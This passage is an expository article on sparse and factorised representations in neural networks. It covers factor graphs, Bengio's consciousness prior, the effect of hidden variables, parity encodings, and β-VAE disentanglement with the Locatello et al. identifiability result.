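# Sparsity and Factorisation as Constraints on What Neural Networks Learn to Represent

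## What sparse and factorised representations are

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and the numbers it produces between input and output form its internal representation of that input. In most trained networks, this representation is hard for people to read because many units respond at once and each takes part in many computations. Some researchers therefore want representations that are sparse, meaning that few things are active, connected or dependent on one another, or factorised, meaning that they split into parts that each carry one component. They expect such representations to be easier to understand and to carry over better to new situations. Critics reply that capable networks need dense, overlapping representations, so imposing sparsity reduces performance.

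### Representations, features and units

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, treat the representation of an input as its pattern of activation, meaning which units respond and how strongly. They contrast one-hot codes with distributed codes. In a one-hot code, each unit stands for one category and exactly one unit is on, so ten units can distinguish ten inputs. In a distributed code, any combination of units can be on, so ten on-off units can distinguish 1,024 inputs. The distributed code can distinguish more inputs because each unit helps describe many of them.

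A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space (the space with one axis per unit). If the direction runs along a single axis, one unit represents the feature. Interpretability researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Early researchers hoped to find monosemantic units. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review evidence that single neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text) are often polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. They also acknowledge that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, which complicates any claim that features are sparse.

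### Why data alone do not settle the solution

An inductive bias, or prior, is anything that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one because many solutions fit any finite training set. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) base this need on the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm generalises best on every distribution.

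Lehman and Stanley (2026) give a simple example in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Suppose a learner sees y = |x| only for x between −1 and 1. A triangle wave that repeats every two units also fits those data perfectly, so more data from that interval would not distinguish the two functions. But at x = 2, the absolute value is 2 and the wave is 0.

Two networks can compute the same function and represent it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one picture shows everything the network does. The first came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing among variants, and the researchers trained the second by gradient descent to draw the same image. The bred network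 came close to what the researchers call a unified factored representation, in which each regularity is encoded once and kept separate from the others. The trained network had scattered the regularities and mixed them together. This is a toy domain with one image per network, but it shows that good performance is not evidence of a well-organised representation.

A bias is hard if it forbids other solutions and soft if it only penalises them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates both with the convolutional network, an image model. The usual design is a fully connected network with most connections removed and the rest forced to share weights across positions, which is a hard constraint. A soft version would keep every connection but penalise the weights that a convolutional network lacks and differences between the weights that it would share. The paper's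 other example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty of γ^j·w_j² on the coefficient of x^j, where γ is greater than 1. The fit stays straight when the data lie on a straight line but can still use the higher terms when the data bend.

Wilson considers hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He cites experiments in which a soft bias towards a symmetry often worked as well as building the symmetry in when it was exact, and significantly better when it was approximate or absent. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about language models and linguistics, likewise argues that soft constraints affect what large networks learn more than hard limits on what they can express do.

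The mathematics behind this view is short. Give each candidate solution h a prior probability P(h) before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error of h exceeds its error on n training examples by at most

Δ · √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n],

where Δ is the range of the error. The number of candidates does not appear, so a learner can keep a huge space of solutions as long as the prior favours the right ones. Take Δ = 1 and ignore the δ term. With 10,000 examples, a solution with prior probability 2^−100 has a gap of at most 0.06, and one with 2^−1000 a gap of at most 0.19. With a million examples the figures fall to 0.006 and 0.019. A good prior therefore buys less as data grow, a point Goyal and Bengio make too when they describe priors as "training data in disguise". They look for the benefit in transfer to new tasks with few examples.

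Apart from generalisation, hard constraints are useful for interpreting a network, because a reader can skip a weight only if it is exactly zero, not merely small.

### Ten binary variables

A table of the joint distribution of ten variables that are each 0 or 1 lists a probability for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Because the probabilities sum to one, 1,023 of them are free parameters. Such a table can represent any joint distribution of the variables, but it grows quickly as variables are added. For 100 binary variables, it would contain about 10^30 numbers, according to lecture slides from UMass.

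A model that treats all ten variables as independent needs only ten numbers, one per variable. UT Dallas' *Bayesian Networks* slides call this model boring because the value of one variable gives no information about any other.

A chain, in which each variable depends directly only on the one before it, lies in between. It takes 19 numbers, one for the first variable and two for each of the other nine (the probability of a 1 after a 0, and after a 1). The chain assumes conditional independence, so once you know the ninth variable, knowing the first eight doesn't help you predict the tenth. *Graphical Models in a Nutshell* (Koller, Friedman and colleagues, 2007) gives a medical example. Pneumonia can cause lung infiltrates, which an X-ray may pick up. The X-ray is informative about pneumonia, but not to a doctor who already knows whether there are infiltrates.

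The chain excludes any influence that skips a link. If the first two variables are independent fair coin flips and the third is 1 exactly when they differ, no chain in that order can express the relationship, because given the second variable alone, the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Variables can still be correlated along the whole length of the chain. Suppose the first variable is a fair coin flip and each later one copies its predecessor with probability 0.9. If neighbours agree 90% of the time, the first and tenth variables agree about 57% of the time.

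If nine of the variables depend only on the tenth, the model takes 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 numbers, the same as the chain, but the consequences are quite different. So a researcher who assumes "few dependencies" still has to find out which ones.

Factor graphs can represent all of these cases. Koller and colleagues define a factor as a function that assigns a non-negative number to each setting of some subset of the variables. The joint distribution is the product of all the factors, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The full table is a single factor over ten variables, the chain is nine factors over neighbouring pairs, and independence is ten factors over one variable each. Any distribution has a factor graph, so the assumption is that the graph is sparse, meaning that each factor involves only a few variables.

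### Five properties that come apart

Writers on this subject use "sparse" and "factorised" for at least five different things.

| Property | What it describes | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical independence | The distribution over the variables | Learning some values never changes the odds on the rest |
| Sparse factor graph | The same distribution | It is a product of functions of a few variables each |
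| Activation sparsity | The network's units on one input | Few are non-zero |
| Weight sparsity | The network's connections, whatever the input | Few are non-zero |
| Factored subspaces | The geometry of activations over many inputs | Each component of the data-generating process has its own subspace |

Independent variables always have a sparse factor graph, but the converse is false. The copying chain has only nine small factors, yet no two of its variables are independent. Independent variables can also become dependent once another variable is observed. In the medical example, pneumonia and tuberculosis occur independently, and both can cause infiltrates. If a patient is known to have infiltrates, ruling out pneumonia makes tuberculosis more likely.

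Neither property of the distribution determines how many units are active. If ten units code the ten variables using the values +1 and −1, every unit is always active, however sparse the factor graph is. If the code instead uses 1,024 units, one for each combination of values, exactly one is active at a time. This is as sparse as activation gets, but the code is the full joint table again and doesn't represent the variables separately.

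An early source of the idea of activation sparsity is sparse coding, a method from vision research that describes each image as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary, so most of the coefficients are zero. Bengio and colleagues credit Olshausen and Field (1996) with first proposing features that are often zero.

Sparse weights also don't guarantee sparse activations, or vice versa. If each of ten outputs connects to only one of ten inputs, 90 of the 100 possible weights are zero, but every output is active whenever all the inputs are. Conversely, a fully connected layer with high thresholds may have almost no active units. In practice, the two kinds of sparsity seem to be linked. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) found that increasing weight sparsity also made activations sparser in the residual stream, the running sum that a transformer's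 layers read from and add to. When such a model is easier to understand, it is therefore harder to tell which kind of sparsity is responsible.

Factored subspaces require none of the other four. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generate token sequences from five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. A network needs 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions to track their joint state, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each process in its own subspace. In one set-up, each process's behaviour depends on the outputs of those before it. The factored representation still loses no information, because the processes are independent given the observed tokens. If the processes remain correlated given the tokens, it loses information and predictions get worse.

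Such a representation also need not look sparse. If we rotate the residual stream at random and adjust the weights that read from it to undo the rotation, the subspaces remain orthogonal, but almost every activation and every connected weight becomes non-zero. Inspecting the units one at a time would then reveal no structure.

### What a human reader gains

Each of these properties reduces the number of things a person has to hold in mind. If variables are independent, a person can study each one alone. A sparse factor graph lets the reader take one small function at a time, such as each of the nine two-by-two tables in the chain above. Activation sparsity shortens the list of units to explain on a given input, and weight sparsity shortens the list of connections to trace. On simple tasks, Gao and colleagues found that circuits, the subsets of a network that carry out one behaviour, were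 roughly 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models than in dense models of comparable pretraining loss. With factored subspaces, one can hope to read or alter one component without changing the rest.

But none of them guarantees that the parts mean anything to a person. If you flip two fair coins and record the first coin and whether the two match, those two records are as independent as the coins themselves, so independence doesn't determine which pair is the natural one. The 1,024-unit code has perfectly sparse activations, but each unit stands for a conjunction of ten conditions that nobody has a word for. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability, because maximising it leads to one dictionary element per data point.

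The other properties are no better in this respect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. It also warns that one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that holds on one kind of text may fail on another. In the case of factored subspaces, the components that Shai and colleagues recover are abstract random processes, which they could recognise because they had built them. Data may also allow more than one good factoring. Lehman and Stanley note that a network could organise itself around either the slope of |x| or the frequency of the triangle wave, and both would be orderly.

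### Three claims that the debate runs together

"Sparse representations are right" can mean that the world is sparse, that networks represent it sparsely, or that designers should make them do so. People often conflate these claims, which require different kinds of evidence.

Bengio and colleagues start with assumptions about the world. One prior they list is that only a small fraction of the possible explanatory variables matters for any one observation. A separate prior is that high-level variables relate to one another in simple ways, as in many laws of physics. Goyal and Bengio add "sparsity of dependencies" among variables that people can put into words, such as position and velocity, and Bengio's consciousness prior expresses this as a sparse factor graph over nameable concepts. Whether dependencies are sparse depends on the choice of variables. For example, a ball's next position depends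 on a few quantities, but the pixels that show the ball have many dependencies on one another.

Whether networks represent the world this way is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Shai and colleagues report that transformers favour factored representations even early in training on data that do not quite factor. Kumar and colleagues found that a network trained by gradient descent split up regularities that another network had represented as a whole. Both results come from small artificial tasks and measure different things, so they may conflict less than they seem to.

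To show that designers should impose the constraint, one has to compare networks with and without it and measure its drawbacks. Lehman and Stanley found that unified, factored networks forgot substantially less under repeated fine-tuning, provided that the new material suited the network's organisation. Most of these networks were hand-built or came from Picbreeder, so the result is stronger evidence that the representation helps than that any particular method of producing it does. However, a training loss that copied the representation into new networks also reduced forgetting.

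The claims don't imply one another. If the world is sparse, a constraint adds little when ordinary training already finds the sparse structure, but it might improve both understanding and performance when training misses it. Someone who thinks the world is dense can still want sparse networks because people have to inspect them, and accept that the networks will be less capable.

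## Bengio's proposal that nameable concepts form a sparse factor graph

Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, posted this proposal in 2017 and largely rewrote it two years later. Both versions start from the observation that people take in a great deal but can think about only a few things at once. Those few things are often enough to make a useful prediction. Bengio suggested building the same restriction into learning systems, hoping that they would then learn variables that people have words for.

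### The 2017 version: a large state and a small one

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) uses "consciousness" narrowly to mean attention to information that a person can report, reason about and act on. He leaves aside what experience feels like.

The system he describes has an encoder F, which takes the current observation s_t and its own previous output and computes a representation h_t = F(s_t, h_{t−1}). This state is very large, and Bengio likens it to the content of almost the whole brain. A second network selects a few elements from it,

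c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, z_t),

where z_t is random noise. Bengio calls c_t the conscious state, and in the later version he calls h_t the unconscious one. The noise varies the selection, so the system can try out different interpretations or plans. Finally, a verifier network V(h_t, c_{t−k}) compares the conscious state from k steps ago with the present state and returns a number, such as the probability that the earlier thought was true.

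Bengio's example is a pile of blocks that may fall off a table. The blocks can land in too many ways for anyone to predict every pixel, but it is often easy to predict whether they will end up on or off the table. A conscious state could hold just that prediction, and the verifier could check it afterwards. For this to work, Bengio thinks the system should store a name for each variable separately from its value. If the prediction was "on the table" and the blocks are on the floor, a search for similar content might not match the prediction to the outcome, and the system would lose the chance to learn from its mistake.

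Bengio says that how to train the selection is an open question. If the only goal were accurate prediction, training would favour whatever is trivially predictable. He suggests using the reward from the agent's tasks, perhaps with some pressure towards variety. He also describes the whole constraint as a regularisation term (a penalty added to the training loss) but gives no formula for it.

In the abstract of his talk *From Deep Learning of Disentangled Representations to Higher-level Cognition*, Bengio pairs the consciousness prior with a second prior, which favours variables that an agent can control one at a time. So even early on, he did not expect a small conscious state to be enough for learning the right concepts.

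### The 2019 version: a sparse factor graph

Bengio's 2019 revision of *The Consciousness Prior* mainly adds a claim about probability distributions, along with a memory and a connection to neuroscience.

The proposal draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once without our awareness. We are conscious only of the few pieces of information that enter a workspace of very limited capacity, which broadcasts them to all the other processes. In the lecture *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2021) asks why a brain would have such a bottleneck, and answers that a small workspace is enough if high-level variables depend on one another only a few at a time.

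In the notation of the revision, S = {V_1, …, V_n} is the set of all high-level variables, and

P(S) = (1/Z) ∏_j f_j(S_j),

where S_j is the subset of variables in factor f_j and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The consciousness prior is the assumption that every S_j is small. One variable can still appear in many factors, and a factor can link events that are far apart in time.

Bengio adds that most factors should be strong, meaning that some of the variables in a factor nearly determine the others. He describes this using energy, the negative logarithm of probability up to a constant. Likely combinations have low energy, and each factor should create a "strong dip" in it. For example, a factor over two binary variables might be 99 when they agree and 1 when they differ. With no other factors, one variable then predicts the other 99% of the time, and the energy gap between agreeing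 and differing is log 99, or about 4.6. If the values are 1.2 and 1 instead, the prediction is right only 55% of the time and the gap is about 0.18. Bengio would leave out this second factor because he regards the graph as a rough approximation of the world that helps an agent plan and reason.

This makes the assumption easier to believe, since the world can contain any number of weak dependencies without contradicting it. But many weak dependencies can together have a large effect. Twenty independent clues that each multiply the odds by 1.2 turn even odds into odds of about 38 to 1. A model that drops each clue for being too weak predicts no better than a coin flip, while a dense model would be right about 97% of the time. If the prior makes models less capable, tasks of this kind are a natural place to look for the effect.

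Both versions also link conscious states to language. A further network turns the conscious state into a sentence, and a sentence that the agent hears or reads can evoke a conscious state. The translation loses information, since a mental image is richer than its description. Bengio still expects the link to push the encoder towards elements that are more likely to correspond to words or phrases, because a handful of attended elements has to correspond to a short sentence. Sentences also meet both of his requirements, because they involve few concepts and are worth saying only if they predict something. He expects that an agent built this way could more easily explain itself in words.

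Neither version reports an experiment, so neither measures how much easier a system trained this way would be to interpret or how much capability it would lose. Both end by recommending that future experiments start with toy problems in which the right concepts are known in advance, and leave language out at first so that any concepts the system finds must come from the training method. The 2017 text also suggests comparing the system with standard reinforcement learning systems.

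### Why knife and fork should not be independent

Bengio rejects the goal of making high-level variables completely independent, which was the aim of some earlier disentangling methods, such as certain variational autoencoders. "Knife" and "fork", for example, are separate concepts but not independent, because people often use both at the same meal.

Suppose that 10% of photographs show a knife, 10% show a fork and 8% show both. If the two were independent, only 1% would show both. A model with independent variables can still fit the photographs, but its variables can't include both "knife" and "fork". For example, it could keep "knife" and replace "fork" with a random variable that people have no word for, which is independent of "knife" and combines with it to determine whether a fork appears.

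Goyal and Bengio argue that dependent variables are easy to convert into independent ones, but that the new variables lose the properties that made the old ones useful. They cite a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, which produce images from random inputs that are independent by construction. Many units a few layers after the inputs had a meaning that a word or short phrase could express, but the inputs themselves generally did not. This supports their view that independence and nameability can conflict, though it does not show that the nameable units form a sparse factor graph.

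### Reusable rules and local changes

Goyal and Bengio include the sparse factor graph in a longer list of biases that they think deep learning needs.

| Bias | What it assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nameable variables | A word or short phrase can name most high-level variables | "Hungry" |
| Causal variables | High-level variables act as causes and effects | A person, an action, the object it changes |
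| Local changes | A change in the data starts at one or a few variables or mechanisms | Someone locks doors in a labyrinth |
| Generic knowledge | One rule applies to many instances | Anyone who is hungry looks for food |
| Sparse dependencies | Each factor involves few variables | A dropped ball falls to the ground |
| Short causal chains | A few events explain an outcome, even if they are far apart in time | Keys left at the office in the morning lock someone out at night |
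| Context-dependent processing | Expectations combine with incoming signals at every level | Finding one's way in a dark room |

Generic knowledge lets a system apply what it learns about one person to others, which sparsity alone does not. A factor graph could contain the rule "if John is hungry, he looks for food" and a similar rule for each other person. It would be sparse, but the system would have to learn about each person from that person's data. Goyal and Bengio want a single rule with a blank in it, so that whatever the system learns from John also applies to Mary. A rule with two blanks replaces even more separate rules, since 100 objects form 4,950 pairs and one rule about collisions can cover them all. In a lecture, Bengio extends the point to a made-up object. People who hear "if I had dropped the zog, it would have fallen on the ground" find the sentence plausible without ever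 having seen a zog.

The full graph, with every rule applied to every object, would be too large to store. Goyal and Bengio therefore imagine a system that applies rules to objects only as needed, building just the small part of the graph relevant to the question at hand.

Standard learning theory assumes that the world will keep resembling the training data. Without that assumption or a replacement for it, nothing guarantees that a model will work in new conditions. Goyal and Bengio propose assuming instead that changes are local, meaning that most start at one or a few variables or mechanisms. They give a physical reason: an action takes place at a particular point in space and time, so it directly affects only a few things. They also observe that people can often explain a change in one sentence.

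The chain of ten binary variables, in which each copies its predecessor with probability 0.9, shows why this would help. Suppose the fourth variable stops copying and becomes a coin flip. Someone who stores the chain as 19 numbers has to update only two of them, compared with all 1,024 entries for someone who stores the full table.

Goyal and Bengio chose factor graphs, whose links have no direction, but would mark the variables in a causal factor as causes or effects. They avoid the usual directed graph because it stores one distribution for each variable given all its causes, which combines separate rules about the same variable. A directed graph without cycles also cannot represent quantities that determine each other at equilibrium, such as voltage and current.

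How to learn such a model remained largely open. The first open question Bengio listed in 2021 was how to learn the encoder, the mechanisms and the graph connecting them at the same time.

### A missing common cause makes a sparse graph dense

In the earlier model, nine variables depend only on a tenth, so factors over two variables are enough. If an encoder represents the nine effects but misses their common cause, the distribution over the nine is the joint distribution summed over the missing variable's values. This sum generally can't be written as a product of small factors and needs one factor over all nine variables.

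Suppose, for example, that the cause is a fair coin flip and each effect copies it with probability 0.9. The other effects help predict the ninth only if the cause is unknown. Suppose it is unknown, and four of the first seven effects are 1 and three are 0. If the eighth is 0, the evidence is evenly split and the ninth is 1 with probability 0.5. If the eighth is 1, that probability rises to 0.89. So the eighth effect still helps predict the ninth when the other seven are known, and by symmetry the same is true of any pair of effects.

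Robin, Ambroise and Robin (2017), in *Incomplete graphical model inference via latent tree aggregation*, describe this problem in genetics and ecology, where researchers infer networks from incomplete measurements. Removing a hidden variable from the graph connects all its children to one another, which creates dense patches in a sparse network. Most methods for inferring networks assume sparsity, but the data violate this assumption even when the underlying system satisfies it.

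For variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, the effect has a simple formula. The inverse of the covariance matrix, K, has a zero wherever two variables are independent given all the others. If O stands for the observed variables and H for the hidden ones, the corresponding matrix for the observed variables alone is

K_O − K_OH K_H⁻¹ K_HO.

The first term is sparse if the observed variables have few direct links. The second is generally dense, but its rank is at most the number of hidden variables. If one hidden variable influences nine observed ones, the second term links all 36 pairs of them, but nine numbers are enough to specify it. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, prove that the two terms can be separated under conditions that roughly require each observed variable to have few direct links and each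 hidden variable to spread its influence over many observed ones.

This result helps Bengio's case because density can be a sign of a missing variable. A learner that finds nine quantities that all depend on one another could look for a tenth that explains them. Goyal and Bengio describe people doing something similar when they coin a new word because they cannot explain a change simply with existing ones. But Robin and colleagues point out that infinitely many full graphs can produce the same pattern among the observed variables. They get a unique graph by assuming that it is a tree, that no two hidden variables are neighbours and that each hidden variable has at least three neighbours.

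Imposing sparsity too early could also be risky. If the encoder has missed the common cause, a penalty on large factors would remove real dependencies and make predictions worse. The penalty might instead push the encoder to find the cause, as Bengio hopes, but neither version of his paper shows when to expect this.

### Parity and the cost of extra variables

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of ones. If all ten-bit strings with an even number of ones are equally likely, any nine of the bits are independent coin flips, but together they determine the tenth.

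No collection of smaller factors can represent this distribution. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for logical formulas made of clauses, each of which rules out some settings of the variables it mentions. If a clause rules out a string with an odd number of ones but doesn't mention one of the bits, it also rules out the string with that bit flipped, which has an even number of ones and should be allowed. Every clause must therefore mention every bit, and the formula needs 2^(n−1) clauses, or 512 for ten bits. The argument also applies to factor graphs, because a string has probability zero only if some factor is zero on it.

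But parity becomes easy to factorise with extra variables. The first records whether the first two bits contain an odd number of ones, and each later one updates this record with the next bit. Ten bits need eight of these running parities. Each is determined by two other variables, so each needs a factor over three variables. A last factor requires the eighth running parity to equal the tenth bit. These nine factors have 68 entries, while the full table has 1,024, and summing out the running parities recovers the original distribution exactly.

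Emdin and colleagues also prove that, for n bits and s extra variables, some clause must contain at least n/(s + 1) variables. With 100 bits and four extra variables, some clause must contain at least 20. Limiting every clause to three variables takes at least 33 extra variables, and the running-parity chain uses 98.

Most relationships are much harder to encode. *The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026) shows that, with extra variables, any yes-or-no function of n bits can be encoded in about √(2^n) clauses, and that some functions need about that many. For 100 bits, this is around 10^15 clauses. These clauses can be any length, and requiring short ones cannot reduce how many are needed. A small set of variables can form only a limited number of short clauses, so if every clause must be short, the functions that need this many clauses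 also need an enormous number of extra variables.

So the sparse factor graph limits which variables a system uses and affects how many more it needs, but it doesn't limit what the system can express, provided that the system may add variables. Without restrictions on the variables, the assumption rules nothing out. For any distribution over ten bits, one can add a single variable with 1,024 possible values, one for each combination, and link it to each bit with a two-variable factor. Every factor is then small in Bengio's sense, but the factor over the new variable alone still contains the full table.

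Bengio also requires that a word or phrase can name each variable, which rules out this trick. People can understand and use the phrase "whether the number of ones so far is odd", but the 1,024-valued variable has no description shorter than a list. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its claims about language.

### What short sentences are evidence for

Bengio motivates the sparse factor graph by noting that each sentence, like each fact or rule in classical symbolic AI, involves only a few concepts. Goyal and Bengio add that such sentences are surprisingly predictive. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few variables and is nearly always right, but it is very hard to find rules this simple for pixels.

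One weakness of this argument is that sentences leave things out. A dropped ball will not reach the ground if there is a table under it, if it hangs on a string or if it is full of helium. Speakers don't mention these conditions because listeners assume they are absent. The number of concepts in a sentence is therefore only a lower limit on the number of variables that matter. Sentences are also a biased sample of regularities. As Bengio says, people don't bother to state weak regularities, and a regularity that involved fifty variables would not fit into a sentence. Sentences would therefore make the world seem sparse even if most of its structure were not.

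Limited working memory could also explain why people speak in short sentences. If they can hold only a few items in mind, they will do so whether or not the world's dependencies are sparse. Goyal and Bengio suggest that the workspace is small because the world's high-level dependencies are sparse, but they also suggest that evolution may have enforced the sparsity of the factor graph by limiting working memory. In the second case, the human model of the world is sparse, but the world itself may not be. Goyal and Bengio also link short causal chains to the limits of short-term memory.

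A person who cannot think about 100 bits at once can still compute their parity by going through them one by one and remembering only whether the number of ones so far is odd. Similarly, speakers can describe a complicated dependency among many variables in short sentences if they name the intermediate results. We would therefore expect short sentences whether the world is sparse or dense. Better evidence would be how accurate the short statements are and how many new concepts people have to introduce to make them accurate. Physics has laws that relate a few quantities and hold almost everywhere, but physicists also choose to study systems for which such laws exist.

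Machines could help separate the two explanations because they don't share the limits of human working memory. One could train models on data without any language, varying only how many variables each factor may involve, and compare their predictions. If accuracy stopped improving at three or four variables, that would be evidence that the limit comes from the world. Bengio's advice to leave language out of the first experiments suits this test. Evidence of a workspace inside language models would be less decisive, since they learn from text that people wrote.

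### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Bengio applies the prior only to concepts that people can reason about explicitly. He follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in distinguishing system 1, which is fast and intuitive, from system 2, which is slow and deliberate. A Go player can sense that a move is good without being able to say why, and almost anyone can recognise a dog in a picture. Bengio assigns such abilities to system 1. In the 2021 lecture, he says that most of the knowledge in our brains is implicit and cannot be verbalised.

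Goyal and Bengio describe words as mostly pointers to this implicit knowledge. We can name the skill of riding a bicycle and say how it relates to other things, but we cannot explain how we do it. They therefore propose one subsystem that uses the sparse structure where it exists and another that models the rest.

This division partly answers the objection that capable systems need dense representations. The prior allows a dense encoder, so a Go program could keep whatever tangled pattern recognition it needs. But the program might play worse if every decision had to pass through a few nameable variables, because these could leave out much of what makes a move strong.

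The division also limits what a human reader would gain. Suppose such a program gave a weak group of stones as the reason for a move. The reader could follow the step from weakness to move and check whether the program treated weak groups consistently. But the judgement that the group was weak would come from the encoder, and the prior would not help the reader understand it.

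## Disentangling by statistical independence

The β-VAE is the best-known method that pushes a network's variables towards statistical independence, the approach Bengio objected to. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *β-VAE* as a way to find the variables behind a set of images without labels. They call a representation disentangled if each unit responds to one underlying variable, such as an object's size, and hardly responds to the others. They reasoned that if size and position vary independently in the images, a network that has to summarise each image in a few independent numbers may use size and position as two of them.

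### How the β-VAE works

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and returns a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each of a small number of latent variables. The training procedure draws each value z_j from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder turns these values back into an image. The random draw limits how much information a latent variable can carry, because the decoder cannot reliably distinguish two images by that variable alone if their means differ by much less than σ_j.

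Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution q(z|x) and a fixed prior p(z), in which the latents are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1.

For one latent, the penalty before multiplying by β is ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1). It is zero only when the encoder returns mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a latent that does this for every image carries no information. If a latent's values have variance 1 over the whole data set and the encoder's σ_j is 0.1, the penalty averages log 10, or about 2.3. Storing the variable then improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than 2.3 when β = 1, or more than 9.2 when β = 4. A variable that affects only a few pixels may not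 raise it that much. If the encoder drops the variable or stores it less precisely, the decoder has to average over its possible values, which blurs the image.

Averaged over all images, the penalty is the sum of three quantities: the information that the latents carry about the image, the total correlation (a measure of how far the latents are from independence) and the mismatch between each latent's own distribution and the prior. Raising β puts more weight on all three, so it pushes the latents towards independence but also pushes them to discard information about the image. Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on the total correlation alone.

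### What raising β gained and lost

Higgins and colleagues tested the method on 737,280 images of a heart, an oval or a square, covering every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. To score a model, they took pairs of images that shared one of these properties and differed at random in the rest. They used a simple linear classifier to predict the shared property from the average differences in the latents.

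Higgins and colleagues report 99.23% accuracy for a β-VAE with β = 4 and 61.58% for an ordinary VAE. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for finding independent signals, reached 42.03%, slightly below the 45.75% for raw pixels. The researchers warn that independent latents do not necessarily correspond to the variables that generated the data.

A person can inspect such a model by changing one latent while holding the others fixed and watching how the image changes. On pictures of chairs, the β-VAE had separate latents for viewing angle, width and leg style, while the ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. On photographs of celebrities, one latent turned an elderly man into a younger woman, changing both age and gender, which most people would count as separate variables.

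Raising β also made the images blurrier and lost some variables that change few pixels. If β was too high, disentanglement got worse too, because the latents no longer had room for all the variables and mixed them again. The best value depends on the data and the network. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the simple shapes, 5 for the chairs and 250 for the celebrities. They recommend choosing β by using some labels or by looking at what each latent does, so the choice requires someone who already recognises the right variables.

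### Rotating two independent variables

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone cannot replace that person.

Suppose the size z₁ and brightness z₂ of an object are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

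The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which a rotation preserves. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. But each one mixes the two original variables. If size goes up by 1 and brightness stays the same, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images from u as the original decoder does from z. The two models give every image the same probability, so we can't use unlabelled images to choose between them, however many we have. The earlier example of two coins, where one can record either the second coin or whether the two match, is a discrete version of the same problem.

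The theorem shows that, for any two or more independent variables with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave their distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. For two variables spread evenly over a square, one such map stretches each variable into a Gaussian, rotates the pair and squeezes each result back into its original range. Rotating the variables directly would not work because it would tilt the square.

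That construction needs nonlinear maps, which neural networks can learn. If the observations are a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian signals, ICA can recover the signals. Locatello and colleagues note that Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this guarantee fails for nonlinear mixtures. Their own theorem adds an explicit way to build a completely entangled alternative.

One possible reason the β-VAE sometimes finds the right variables is that VAEs treat the spread of each latent separately. Rolínek and others (2019), cited in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020), trace a preference for certain axes to this treatment. In a simplified example, suppose the decoder needs size to within 0.1 but brightness only to within 0.5. Storing them in separate latents takes log 10 + log 2, or about 3.0 nats. After a 45-degree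 rotation, both latents affect size, so both must be precise, and the same reconstruction error takes about 3.95 nats. The preference for separate variables in this example comes from the encoder's noise, and it would disappear if size and brightness needed equal precision, because both codes would then take the same number of nats.

### What 12,000 models showed

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such biases work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods related to the β-VAE on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each. All the models had the same architecture and ten latents, so the differences came from the penalty and the seed.

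The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good setting if it had a better seed.

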